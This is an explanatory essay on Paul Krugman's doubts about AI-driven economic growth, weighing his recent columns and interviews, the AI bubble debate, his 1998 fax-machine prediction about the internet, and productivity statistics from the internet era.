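# Paul Krugman's Doubts About AI-Driven Growth: His Critics and His Forecasting Record

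## What Krugman has said about AI and economic growth

Paul Krugman is an American economist who won the 2008 Nobel Memorial Prize for his work on international trade and economic geography. He wrote a column for The New York Times from 2000 to 2024, and now teaches at the City University of New York and publishes a newsletter on Substack. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, he has written often about AI's effect on the economy, and he has mostly doubted that large effects would come soon. People respond to his doubts partly because of his standing and partly because he predicted in 1998 that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, called Krugman the greatest economics writer in the world, quoted the fax-machine line, and suggested that he has a blind spot about new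 technologies.

Krugman's position on AI contains at least four claims: that the technology is impressive, that its economic benefits will come slowly, that they may be modest, and that the companies paying for it may not capture them. Critics often treat these as a single claim, but a person can hold any of them without the others. Electricity, for example, took a long time to produce economic benefits, but they were enormous.

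### The productivity terms

Economists measure productivity in two main ways. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. For a whole country that means gross domestic product (GDP) divided by total hours. Total factor productivity is output relative to all inputs, capital as well as labor. If a factory doubles its machinery and each worker turns out more as a result, labor productivity rises, but total factor productivity rises only if output has grown by more than the extra machinery accounts for. A common approximation is:

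growth in output per hour ≈ growth in total factor productivity + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

Because capital's share of income is about a third, a 3 percent rise in capital per hour raises output per hour by about 1 percent, even without technical progress. Economists often treat total factor productivity as a measure of technological progress. But in *Will A.I. transform the economy, and if so, how?*, Krugman (2023) repeated the old warning that it is a "measure of our ignorance", the part of growth that nobody can otherwise explain.

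The distinction matters for AI because data centers add a vast amount of capital. It came up in *Talking With Azeem Azhar* (June 2026), Krugman's interview with the technology analyst who founded the newsletter Exponential View. Azhar pointed out that the AI company Anthropic earns close to $10 million per employee, against about $400,000 at a firm like McKinsey. Krugman asked what the figure would be per dollar of invested capital. He said New Jersey's oil refineries also have enormous revenue per employee because they have almost no employees. Azhar answered that Anthropic had raised tens of billions of dollars, not hundreds, but conceded that nobody outside the company knew how much of that went into building the next model.

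Krugman told Azhar that AI now felt like another "Solow moment". The term refers to Robert Solow, the founder of modern growth theory, who remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Economists call this the Solow paradox. Productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, for about a decade.

### The 2023 columns

Krugman first wrote about ChatGPT in December 2022, about a week after its release. He guessed that quite a few knowledge jobs might be replaceable and that society would be richer for it in the long run, but he did not say when (Krugman, 2022).

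The column that critics quote, *A.I. May Change Everything, but Probably Not Too Quickly*, appeared on March 31, 2023. Krugman wrote that nobody really knows how large the effects of AI will be, but he based a view of how quickly they would come on history.

Intel introduced the microprocessor in 1971, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for the next half century. The economic payoff didn't come until the 1990s. Krugman explained the delay with a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Electric motors became widely available in the 1890s, when factories were cramped, multistorey buildings because a steam engine in the basement drove all the machines through shafts, gears and pulleys. Once each machine had its own motor, a manufacturer could spread out over a single floor with wide aisles and an assembly line. But people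 needed time to see this and rebuild, so the big gains came only after the First World War. In the text syndicated by the Oman Observer (2023), Krugman added that the lag for computers was about as long.

He also raised two puzzles that fit the story less well. The computer-driven boom lasted only around a decade, and the much longer boom from the 1940s to about 1970 seemed to depend on technologies, such as the internal combustion engine, that were already decades old. Although David's history is a reason to wait for a payoff, the postwar boom is a reason to distrust any growth forecast, optimistic or pessimistic, that starts from the latest invention.

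Krugman wrote the disputed sentence near the end: "Large language models in their current form shouldn't affect economic projections for next year". He added that they probably shouldn't have a large effect on projections for the next decade either. *Paul Krugman on AI*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the passage and what follows it, where Krugman allowed that long-run growth prospects looked better than they had before computers could imitate people so well.

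The phrase "in their current form" limits Krugman's ten-year forecast to models like those of early 2023. He guessed more loosely that "ChatGPT and whatever follows" were "probably an economic story for the 2030s". Business Insider combined the two claims, reporting that he thought ChatGPT and its successors were unlikely to transform the US economy within the next decade. But the column appeared in March 2023, less than seven years before the 2030s, so it left room for the successors to matter within ten years. The qualifier also makes the ten-year forecast hard to score, because much stronger models have replaced the ones it covered.

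Taylor (2023) reported in *Nobel laureate Paul Krugman dampens expectations over A.I. like ChatGPT* that Krugman's closing point was about the federal budget. He thought it made little sense to predict both radically faster growth from AI and a fiscal crisis, because faster growth would bring in far more tax revenue.

Krugman sounded much more optimistic when he returned to the subject that October. Goldman Sachs had projected that AI would add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth over a decade, or about 15 percent in total, and he called this plausible. He compared it to the boom of 1995 to 2005, which left productivity about 12 percent above its earlier trend, and thought AI was arguably a more profound innovation than the technology behind that boom. He said that if the optimistic estimates were at all right, growth over the next decade would be much higher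 than conventional estimates of 1.8 percent.

Krugman thus endorsed a 15 percent gain as reasonable in the same year as his March column, and the two positions are hard to reconcile. An extra 1.5 points on a base of 1.8 is a very large change to a ten-year projection. Perhaps he had better models in mind by then, or meant only that the Goldman number was not absurd. He did repeat that nobody really knows.

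### The conversations of 2025 and the June 2026 post

In March 2025 Krugman interviewed Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who has studied information technology since the 1980s. Brynjolfsson argued that firms must reorganize before a general technology pays, and he had bet the growth economist Robert Gordon that productivity in the 2020s would grow significantly faster than official projections. In *How Should We Think About the Economics of AI?* (2025) Krugman accepted the history but kept prodding at it. He admitted that in the late 1990s he had expected a much more sustained rise in productivity than the one that came. When Brynjolfsson said that GDP leaves out the value of free online services, Krugman asked whether it hadn't also left out the great public health gains of the early twentieth century. He even brought up *Dilbert*, the office comic strip: the offices in its early-1990s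 cartoons looked much like those of recent years, which made him wonder how much reorganizing had gone on. (He called this a stupid indicator himself.)

Three months later, in *Talking AI With Martin Wolf*, Krugman went further. Wolf, chief economics commentator of the Financial Times, put to him the electrification case that AI's effects would be bigger than many people think but would also take longer. Krugman replied, "In principle, that should be my view." But his impression was that companies were rushing to put AI into everything before anyone had proved it useful, and that search engines he relied on had got worse as a result. He compared the mood to that of the period when firms were adding "blockchain" to their names. He said AI was certainly "something major", but whether it was truly revolutionary was "up in the air".

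The change in Krugman's argument is easy to miss because his tone stayed the same. In 2023 he used electrification to explain why the payoff from AI would be late, but he still expected one. If companies are instead adopting AI before they have a use for it, the comparison with electrification is no longer a reason to expect a payoff, and the doubt is about its size rather than its timing.

By June 2026, Krugman was arguing that AI's likely economic effect should be judged against several historical precedents. In the free introduction to *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026), the rest of which is for paying subscribers, he calls AI "certainly not a passing fad" and says that nobody knows how it will affect the economy. He considers electrification a useful precedent but wants two others given equal weight: the postwar boom, which happened without radical new technology, and the computer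 boom, which ended early. The three cases suggest effects of different sizes, so weighing them equally gives little basis for a confident estimate of AI's effect.

### How firmly he holds each claim

Krugman has never seriously doubted that AI is an important technology. In December 2025 he told the investor Paul Kedrosky that he was a skeptic by temperament, but found it "mind boggling" that machines now routinely did things researchers had failed for decades to make them do, such as recognizing a cat. In July 2026, in the free introduction to *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, he called AI "clearly a major technological shock".

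Krugman is fairly firm that the payoff from AI is slow, though he has changed how he puts it. In 2023 he based a forecast on history. In November 2026 he noted that the payoffs "still aren't clear in the data". The Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, likewise judge the effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far.

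Krugman admits that he has no settled view on whether the payoff from AI will be modest. In *Talking With Paul Kedrosky* (2025), he said he felt "completely at sea" on AI, and in *The Economics of Technological Change* (March 2026), he disclaimed any "special insights" into what AI will do. His more pessimistic view of AI and wages, from October 2026, is mainly about how the gains are divided.

### Whether the AI boom is a bubble

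Krugman doubts that the companies paying for AI will get their money back, though he is less confident of this than his headlines suggest. In *Lunch Money with Paul Krugman and Heather Cox Richardson* (May 2026), he defined a bubble as investment that has no realistic chance of paying off commercially on the scale of the money going in, but that people keep making because others do. The definition leaves out social value, so AI could be very useful and still be a bubble. He thought revenue would most likely never justify the spending. But he also thought the chance of one, two or three lasting and very profitable winners was "not that remote", because only a handful of American firms compete in AI, compared with hundreds of firms in the dot-com years.

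Azhar made the opposite case to him a few weeks later. His team estimated that customers were spending $150 billion a year on AI at the end of May 2026, and that this was growing much faster than mobile phones or the internet had. The estimate avoided double-counting when one AI company pays another. The revenue was roughly enough to cover depreciation on the past year's capital spending, although it would have to double "again and again" to keep up with later commitments. Azhar granted that the quality of the financing had worsened over nine months, but he did not think it was as bad as before earlier crashes. He expected any failure to be limited to particular firms with risky-looking debt, such as Oracle or CoreWeave. His view had also changed since 2025, when, as Derek Thompson reported, he put data-center spending at about $400 billion against $60 billion of AI revenue, a wider gap than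 in the telecoms or railroad booms.

Krugman replied that it was odd for revenue to be only about half a percent of GDP when AI-related stocks made up 40 percent of the S&P 500. The gap may be larger than he said, because Azhar mentioned later in the conversation that only two-thirds of the past year's revenue came from the United States, which would put American spending nearer 0.3 percent of GDP. Azhar answered that the AI-related companies also earn a large share of the market's profits, and that railroads made up 60 percent of the US market in 1900, after their own busts. Krugman then asked about the California gold rush, when the reliable money was in selling picks, shovels and blue jeans. Azhar had less of an answer to this. He had spoken to 30 finance businesses in New York, all of which planned to spend more on AI, but none could point to even a tenth of a percent of improvement from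 what they had already spent.

In October Krugman (2026), in *AI Versus Everything Else*, described answers to whether AI is a bubble as "at best educated guesses". He was much surer that AI spending is already crowding out other investment by competing for the same credit and resources. He argued that with the economy near full employment, data centers push up interest rates and everyone else builds less. The 1990s boom had no such effect because money from abroad financed it. Figures from the Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, fit this account. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

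Krugman told Furman and the economist Jared Bernstein on November 12 that he was "surprisingly uncertain" whether AI was a bubble. The dot-com precedent still worried him because the big spenders of that era captured little of the gain. But he acknowledged that Azhar understood the technology better than he did and had reasons for thinking that the investment made sense. He also saw no popular craze like that of the late 1990s, when bars showed the business channel CNBC instead of sports.

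Furman saw arguments on both sides. In favor of a bubble, he noted that nothing ties customers to one AI model and that older models work well for most purposes. But he was cautious about calling one, partly because he had called Tesla a bubble in April 2017, when the market valued it above Ford and General Motors although it made fewer than 100,000 cars a year. The stock has since risen by about 2,000 percent, and he doubts that any collapse could now prove him right. He also pointed to what he called "small probabilities of infinity". A 2 percent chance of owning a business worth $50 trillion is worth $1 trillion, before discounting for time or risk, so a valuation can look absurd given the most likely outcome and still be defensible. In *bubbel trubbel* (2026), the transcript of the conversation, Furman adds that he keeps his savings in a global index fund, which amounts to a bet that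 there is no bubble. His argument shows why the question is so hard to settle, but it would justify almost any price for a company with even a small chance of a large enough payoff.

Krugman is more definite about what would follow a crash. On November 8, with the stocks of the largest data-center operators down 27 percent from their peak, he wrote in the free introduction to *After the Bubble Bursts* (2026) that the bubble's collapse would "almost surely" bring a recession, probably worse than the one after the 1990s boom. Furman published a much milder estimate the next day. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he calculated that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported, and that including the stock market boom brought the total to 0.6 percent. Losing both would take about half a point off growth in the first year and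 a quarter point in the second. He called this "nothing resembling a recession", but warned that it came from just one model. In May Krugman had made the same point about imports and concluded that a collapse would hurt the domestic economy less than one might think. He does not explain in the free introduction why he now expects worse.

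## The 1998 internet prediction and how critics use it

Critics who hold Krugman's record against his views on AI nearly always cite his sentence comparing the internet's economic impact to the fax machine's. He wrote it in 1998, while teaching at MIT, and expected events to confirm it "by 2005 or so". It was one of six short predictions that Red Herring, a Silicon Valley business magazine, printed after his article in its June issue. Critics seldom mention the article, though it shows how he went wrong.

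### The article and its source

*Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (Krugman, 1998) is about other people's bad forecasts. Krugman discusses *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurist Herman Kahn. Kahn expected living standards to double by the end of the century while people worked 30 hours a week and took 13 weeks of vacation. Krugman thought Kahn had expected too much of technology. Kahn had listed 100 innovations as "very likely" by 2000, and by Krugman's count only about a third had arrived. The missing ones included undersea cities, radical new power sources and housecleaning robots.

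Krugman argued that improvements in computers had mattered little, for two reasons. First, he said a computer's raw power is an input, and its usefulness had not kept pace. Word processing, for example, had hardly improved since the late 1980s. Second, he thought the progress was confined to a small part of the economy. Silicon Valley employed about a third of 1 percent of American workers, and information technology as a whole no more than 3 or 4 percent.

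Krugman's own count of Kahn's successes undermines this argument. He reported that they were mainly in information processing, and that Kahn had foreseen home computers that people would use to search databases and communicate. He could not think of one important technology since 1967 that Kahn had missed. Kahn's record was therefore a poor reason to doubt forecasts about computer networks, even if it justified doubts about forecasts of undersea cities. A simple count also gives lasers the same weight as undersea cities. The economist Joshua Gans, in Digitopoly's *Can economists forecast technological progress?* (2014), pointed out that lasers, the first item on Kahn's list, made fiber-optic cables and so the broadband internet possible.

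Krugman caused some of the later confusion about where the sentence appeared. When Business Insider asked him about it in 2013, he said he had written it for the 100th anniversary of the New York Times Magazine, in an essay written as if from 2098. Snopes, the fact-checking site, found that the anniversary essay dates from September 1996 and doesn't contain the sentence. The economist William Anderson, in Mises Wire's *Krugman's Keynesianism Has Made Him Wrong about Much More Than Economic Theory*, attributed the sentence to Time magazine, perhaps because he misread "the Times magazine" in Krugman's reply. Snopes misdates the issue that carried the sentence to June 10, the day the Internet Archive saved a copy of the page.

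### Metcalfe's law

Krugman predicted that the growth of the internet would "slow drastically" once people noticed the flaw in Metcalfe's law. Robert Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, said that a network's value grows with the square of its number of members. His law is based on the number of possible connections between pairs of members. A network of n members has n(n − 1)/2 of them, so ten people have 45 and a hundred have 4,950. The count is correct, but value grows at the same rate only if the average connection is worth as much in a large network as in a small one. Krugman objected that "most people have nothing to say to each other!"

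Specialists have made the same objection more carefully. In *Metcalfe's Law is Wrong* (2006), Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly called the law one of the most "dangerously influential" ideas of the internet boom. They proposed that the value of a network with n members grows as n log n. If a person's second most valuable contact is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the network's total value to that person grows only with the logarithm of its size. When membership rises from one million to two million, the network's value quadruples under Metcalfe's formula but slightly more than doubles under n log n. In *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networking*, Metcalfe maintained that value grows with the square of membership. *Emergence of Metcalfe's Law* (2023) cites a later test on data from Facebook and Tencent that supported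 him.

Krugman may well have been right about the flaw in Metcalfe's law, but his forecast doesn't follow from it. Even under n log n, a network becomes more valuable to each member as it grows, and a person has a reason to join if it includes just a few people worth writing to. Consumer spending also counts against his forecast. In *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic*, Odlyzko (2017) argued that people have always spent more on connecting with each other than on professional content. Just before smartphones arrived, cellular operators earned almost all their money from voice calls and texts.

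### Scoring the six predictions

Official statistics show whether most of the predictions on the list were right. The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private nonfarm business sector* (2012) for productivity and the same agency's *Consumer prices in 1999* (2000) for inflation. Data on internet use come from the Census Bureau's *Households With a Computer and Internet Use* (2010), and employment data come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Full-time and part-time employees* (2025). The fourth prediction has two parts, which need separate scores.

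| Prediction, with Krugman's hedges | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Productivity "will drop sharply this year" | Output per hour grew 2.9% in 1998, against 1.5% in 1997 | Wrong |
| 2. Inflation in 1999 "will probably be more than 3 percent" | Consumer prices rose 2.7% | Wrong, narrowly |
| 3. American triumphalism will evaporate "within two or three years" | A recession came in 2001, but no official series measures a mood | Too vague |
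| 4a. Internet growth "will slow drastically" | Households online: 18.0% in 1997, 41.5% in 2000, 54.7% in 2003 | Wrong |
| 4b. A fax-sized economic impact will be clear "by 2005 or so" | The answer depends on how one measures impact | Open |
| 5. IT jobs will slow, "then actually turn down"; in ten years "information economy" will sound silly | Jobs in computer systems design: 1.06 million in 1998, 1.13 million in 2003, 1.45 million in 2008 | Wrong on jobs over ten years; the phrase is too vague |
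| 6. A raw-material crunch "sometime in the next 20 years, maybe sooner" | Many raw materials had become much dearer by 2010 | Right, with a wide window |

The first prediction was badly timed. Krugman thought 1997 had been a blip like 1992, when productivity growth reached 4.0 percent before falling to 0.6 percent. Growth instead rose to 3.3 percent in 1999 and 3.4 percent in 2000. In the revised data, 1997 no longer looks like a good year, so the boom he warned readers against had barely begun.

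Critics have sometimes judged the second prediction by a number Krugman did not commit to. Henderson (2010), an economist who wrote a column for Red Herring at the time, noted that inflation never went above 4 percent. But Krugman had said only that it "could easily" do so with "moderate bad luck". His actual forecast missed by a few tenths of a point, and inflation reached 3.4 percent a year later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. His reasoning was less accurate than his forecast. He expected rising wages to push up prices, but energy prices caused the rise in inflation. Inflation excluding food and energy was 1.9 percent in 1999, the lowest since 1965.

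On the third prediction, Krugman said that a mild recession would be enough to change the American mood if Europe or Japan recovered a bit. *Digital Economy 2003*, a US government report, dates a recession from March to November 2001, which is roughly on time. Gans marked this prediction wrong, but it is hard to see what evidence would show that triumphalism had evaporated.

The internet grew more than Krugman led his readers to expect, though a very literal reader could defend his claim about its growth. Traffic on the main American networks rose roughly eightfold between December 1998 and December 2001, by Odlyzko's (2002) estimates, and the share of households online tripled in six years. The literal defense is that the rate of growth fell. Odlyzko found that traffic growth had already slowed to a doubling every year by 1997, and that by 2015 it was only 20 to 30 percent a year in industrialized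 countries.

The fifth prediction looked right for a while. Employment in computer systems design fell by 13 percent between 2001 and 2003. Sargent (2004), in *An Overview of Past and Projected Employment Changes in the Professional IT Occupations*, found that these occupations lost 5.0 percent of their jobs from 2000 to 2002, about three times the rate for all workers. The possible causes he listed included the dot-com crash, the end of work on the Y2K bug, and offshoring, but not the cause Krugman proposed, a slowdown in computing itself. Csorny (2013), in *Careers in the growing field of information technology services*, found that employment grew 37 percent after 2003.

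Henderson gives Krugman credit for the sixth prediction. He even thinks Krugman might have made money by taking a bet on raw materials that Henderson offered him. But a forecaster who allows twenty years for either an oil disruption or a jump in farm prices is taking little risk.

### How critics have used it

Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson argued about the sentence on a mailing list in May 2000, years before its deadline. Bostrom (2000), then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, said he would have thought that Cisco, the network equipment maker, was worth more than the whole fax machine industry, and asked what he was missing. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied that he had also winced at the line and took it for hyperbole. But he suggested that on a logarithmic scale the internet's true impact might be closer to the fax machine's than to the enthusiasts'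 estimates. If the fax machine was worth 1, the internet 10 and the enthusiasts' forecast 1,000, then Krugman was off by a factor of 10 and the enthusiasts by a factor of 100. Hanson agreed that being less wrong did not make Krugman right.

Bostrom's comparison has remained popular. Snopes quotes Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner of *Freakonomics*, who pointed out in 2014 that Google, Amazon and Facebook together were worth over $700 billion, more than the GDP of all but 18 countries. The comparison is a weak test of economic impact because a company's market value is a price for all its expected future profits, while GDP is one year's output. A company can also become very valuable by taking business from others.

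Other economists targeted Krugman's reputation as a forecaster. In the comments on Henderson's 2010 post, the economist Arnold Kling called the prediction a "dramatic counterexample" to the claims of people who constantly cited Krugman's accuracy. In a 2014 Econlib post, Henderson compared it with his own article, which Red Herring had printed nine months before Krugman's. Henderson had argued that cash machines and word processors were plainly saving time, and that if government statistics didn't show it, something was wrong with the statistics. Gans asked why economists forecast technology badly and whether they are worse at it than other people. One of his readers objected that he was generalizing from one economist.

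Other critics use the sentence against views that have little to do with technology. In 2013 people passed it around to discredit Krugman's doubts about Bitcoin. It heads a list of his errors in the Washington Examiner's *Constantly wrong economist warns of 'economists who won't admit they were wrong'*. Anderson treats it as proof that Keynesian economists, who emphasize total spending, cannot understand capital or production. But Krugman's 1998 argument was about how fast technology was improving and how much of the economy it touched, not about spending.

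The writer Poleg, in *Krugman is wrong about the internet. Again*, makes a more interesting case because he compares the reasoning as well as the results. Krugman had argued that offices would survive remote work much as bookshops had survived e-books. Poleg saw the same "failure of imagination" in this argument as in the fax comparison, since both rely on a clever historical analogy that leaves out the new things people will do. Poleg's version of the 1998 quotation omits "or so" and the reference to Metcalfe's law. Restoring "or so" helps Krugman very little, because the prediction would still have been wrong a year or two later.

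In August 2025 the Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle applied Krugman's 1998 prediction to AI. *A famous economist once remarked* (Althouse, 2025) quotes the passage, in which McArdle put the prediction next to Solow's remark about computers and said that people were now asking similar questions about AI. She concluded that productivity gains were a smart bet. She was using Krugman as an example of how a technology looks before its benefits reach the statistics. Unlike Noah Smith's 2026 suggestion that Krugman has a blind spot about new technologies, her argument does not depend on whether he is a good forecaster.

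### Krugman's answers

In 2013 Krugman defended the prediction to Business Insider, saying that he had meant to be "fun and provocative", that the assignment had required technological forecasts, and that he claimed no special expertise in technology. He said Bitcoin was different because the question was whether it worked as money. But the assignment he described was for a 1996 essay, which he had confused with the 1998 Red Herring article. When Snopes pointed out the mix-up, he said that he must have tossed off the article while he was busy with the Asian financial crisis, and that he "got it wrong".

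His fullest admission came in an interview with Henry Blodget that Henderson transcribed in 2014. Krugman said, "I greatly underestimated the economic impact of IT", and added that he had been wrong to doubt a coming productivity boom. By then he had been fairly optimistic about technology for some time. He wrote in December 2012 that the IT revolution "has only begun to have its impact", in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Krugman* post.

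Several people responded to a Krugman newsletter about AI with the old quotation. In April 2023, he replied that the article was a "throwaway piece" that he still didn't remember writing. He again admitted that he had been wrong about the internet "petering out", but this time he used productivity statistics to defend the economic half of the prediction. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* (2021) had already separated the two halves, defending the economic one while giving him "a total zero" for the other.

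Krugman's eventual view was roughly that IT produced a boom he failed to foresee, and that the boom was small by historical standards. Those two claims are compatible, but what he told Erik Brynjolfsson in 2025 is harder to reconcile with his record. He said that in the late 1990s he had expected a more sustained rise in productivity than the one that came, yet in June 1998 he expected no rise at all. Either he changed his mind very soon afterwards or he misremembered again.

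### Whether the 1998 error counts against him on AI

The track-record argument holds that Krugman's doubts about AI deserve little weight because he was wrong about the internet. Its main weakness is how people chose the evidence. If two forecasters each publish 100 independent predictions, and one is spectacularly wrong 5 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, the better forecaster still has a 99.4 percent chance of at least one spectacular miss (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰), and the worse one is practically certain to have one. A critic who looks for a miss will almost certainly find one in either record, so finding it is almost no evidence of which forecaster is better. A miss in a randomly chosen prediction would be much better evidence, because the worse forecaster misses four times as often.

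Krugman's admirers can also be selective, citing the forecasts he got right. In Equitable Growth's *Paul Krugman Was Right*, the economist Brad DeLong conceded that Krugman had been right to expect a long slump after the 2008 crisis, and offered "Paul Krugman is right" as a rule for understanding the economy. A post from Harvard's Belfer Center credits Krugman with recognizing in the 1990s, from Japan's troubles, that a modern economy could suffer a severe breakdown.

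Those successes are in macroeconomics, however, and AI's effect on growth is partly a question about technology. Krugman made that distinction himself in 2013, and it helps defend his views on Bitcoin but not his views on AI. The other predictions on the Red Herring list also turned out badly, and they are somewhat better evidence than the famous sentence because critics didn't pick them for being wrong. But most of the list failed because of one large mistake about technology, his belief in 1998 that computing was overrated. His forecasts for productivity, the internet and IT jobs all came from that belief, and he derived his inflation forecast partly from low productivity growth.

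It therefore matters whether he is making the same mistake about AI. In 1998 he thought people would find little use for the internet, but he has accepted that AI is useful and impressive, so he is not repeating that part of the mistake. In *Hack Apocalypse Now*, from October 2026, Krugman worries that AI will weaken labor and that AI-assisted hacking could make the internet unusable within months. He would have no reason for either worry if he expected AI to matter as little as the fax machine.

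His argument about delay is also new, and it would have helped him in 1998. It rests on Paul David's history of electrification, which Krugman called "one of my favorite economics papers of all time" (quoted in Simanaitis 2023). Anyone who applied the argument to computers in 1998 would have noticed that the microprocessor was 27 years old and that economic gains might come soon. Krugman instead took the lack of gains as evidence that there wouldn't be any. In his 2023 column on AI, he avoids that error by treating slow results as normal for a technology that may still matter a great deal.

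His doubts about the size of the benefits have changed less. In April 2023 he wrote that "we're still living in a material world", where most of what people consume is physical goods or in-person services that the internet hasn't drastically affected. He had used almost the same phrase in 1998 about natural resources, and the argument closely resembles his old point that IT employed only 3 or 4 percent of workers. An industry's size is a poor guide to the effect of its products, because customers throughout the economy may use them. Odlyzko observes that most commercial transactions once involved a telephone, yet nobody spoke of "t-commerce". The 2023 version is better, since Krugman looks at what people buy instead of where they work, but he similarly overlooks how sellers of physical goods can use the technology. A supermarket, for example, can use software to decide what to stock, when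 to reorder and how many people to put on a shift.

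## Productivity growth in the internet era and under AI

In his April 2023 defense of the fax comparison, Krugman argued that a fundamental innovation should bring sustained growth in labor productivity and especially in total factor productivity. He compared growth in the two measures over 25-year periods, partly because 25 years is about a generation and partly because he had made the prediction 25 years earlier. He found no great boom after the rise of the internet and concluded that the skeptics had won the argument "hands down", naming Robert Gordon, whose 2016 book ranks recent inventions far below those of 1870 to 1940. Krugman asked whether readers were sure that broadband had made more difference than the washing machine. About one American household in five had a washing machine in 1920, and by 1970 almost everyone had one or could use one.

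This defends a different claim from the one he made in 1998, because the internet could matter much less than electricity and the washing machine and still matter far more than the fax machine. The defense is also in tension with his 2014 admission that he had greatly underestimated the economic impact of IT.

Krugman had support for the narrower point. Skanda Amarnath, then head of research at the policy group Employ America, told BloombergQuint in 2021 that productivity growth had been much weaker in the internet era, and that investment in software and hardware had slowed too. He saw little effect beyond online shops taking business from stores and new media taking advertising from old media. Such substitution can still make a country richer if an online shop needs fewer hours of work per sale. But a large gain should appear in national productivity figures, and it is hard to find there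 after 2004. The article also recalled the optimism Krugman was arguing against, citing the economist Rudi Dornbusch's 1998 prediction of a boom without end.

### How the choice of period changes the verdict

Growth rates for the years up to 2015 come from *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016), by the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson. The later rates come from two Bureau of Labor Statistics publications, *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Two of the periods overlap because the bureau measures whole business cycles.

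| Period | Growth in output per hour, percent a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7 | Syverson |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5 | Syverson |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8 | Syverson |
| 2005 to third quarter of 2015 | 1.3 | Syverson |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Late 2019 to late 2025 | 2.2 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

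Productivity grew as fast from 1995 to 2004 as it did in the postwar boom. From 2005, as broadband and then smartphones spread, it grew no faster than in the 1970s and 1980s. If growth after 2004 was about 1.4 percent, the average for the 25 years from 1995 to 2019 was roughly 2.0 percent. That is well below the postwar rate but above the 1.7 percent or so of the previous 25 years, and the difference compounds to about 7 percent more output per hour. This gain is disappointing for a technological revolution, but much more than one would expect from the fax machine.

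The internet doesn't explain all of the difference. Erik Brynjolfsson told Krugman in 2025 that the large systems companies installed in the 1990s to manage supply chains and customers probably contributed more to that boom than the internet did. Growth after 2004 might also have been even slower without the internet. Krugman treated this as an excuse, but growth rates alone cannot rule it out.

Noah Smith, who answers Krugman by name, cites studies that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access. He says of the 2023 defense that whether the internet disappointed depends on what one expected, which seems right.

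### Free services and the missing output

GDP values goods at their prices, so it mostly leaves out consumer surplus, the value people get from a good beyond what they pay for it. Consumer surplus is nearly all the value of a free service like Wikipedia or a search engine. Brynjolfsson pointed out to Krugman that Americans spend about eight and a half hours a day looking at screens. His Stanford team has built a measure called GDP-B that tries to count such benefits, and he estimates that those from digital goods are worth trillions of dollars.

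Krugman replied, in 2023 and again in this conversation, that GDP has always missed such gains, so they can explain a slowdown in measured growth only if they have become larger. Brynjolfsson agreed that comparing past and present gains was tricky, because nobody had properly measured the consumer surplus from, say, smallpox vaccines. He also said he had come to think that mismeasurement explained only part of the slowdown, and perhaps not the largest part.

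In *Unmeasured Gains and Losses from Technology*, the economist Dean Baker responds to their conversation by asking what else the statistics miss. He adds working from home and telemedicine to the list of uncounted gains, but he also lists uncounted losses. The consumer price index tracks changes in the price of internet service, but it does not record that a household now more or less has to buy it, often for $80 a month or more. The same is true of smartphones. Baker does not try to total the gains and losses, but he warns that the losses may sometimes be larger.

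In a 2016 paper that is not about Krugman, Syverson estimated how much output was lost to the productivity slowdown. On his measure for the whole economy, quarterly productivity growth was 0.324 percentage points lower after 2004. That difference compounds over 43 quarters, so without the slowdown, output in late 2015 would have been about 15 percent higher (1.00324⁴³ ≈ 1.15), or $2.7 trillion a year. If the slowdown were only a measurement error, the average American would have been getting $8,400 a year in benefits that GDP missed, on top of whatever it already missed in 2004.

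Syverson tested this in four ways:

- Productivity slowed in dozens of countries, and it did not slow more in those that used or produced more information technology.
- The largest published estimate of the internet's consumer surplus, which put a generous value on people's time online, came to less than a third of the missing output. Most estimates were less than a tenth of it.
- For the digital industries to account for the gap, their true output per hour would have had to rise by 363 percent in 11 years.
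- National income had been running ahead of measured output, as one would expect if firms were paying workers to make things they gave away. But this began in 1998, during the boom, and the extra income was profit, not wages.

He considered none of these decisive alone, but together they make it unlikely that free services explain most of the slowdown, at least up to 2015. Brynjolfsson's estimate in the trillions does not change this, because it measures the total value of digital goods in a year rather than the increase in unmeasured value since 2004.

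The evidence therefore supports Krugman's claim that the internet brought no lasting productivity boom. It gives much weaker support to his comparison of the internet with the fax machine. If "impact on the economy" includes what people gain as consumers, the internet had a larger impact because people use it for leisure, which few ever did with fax machines.

### Late payoffs and the productivity J-curve

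Brynjolfsson puts more weight on delay. He, Syverson and Daniel Rock developed the idea of the productivity J-curve, in which a new general-purpose technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it. If a firm with 100 workers takes 10 of them off production to redesign how it works, output falls by a tenth while hours stay the same. Measured productivity therefore falls by a tenth, even though the firm is building something valuable. If the 10 then return to production and the new methods make everyone 20 percent more productive than at the start, output rises from 90 percent of its original level to 120 percent, and measured productivity rises by a third.

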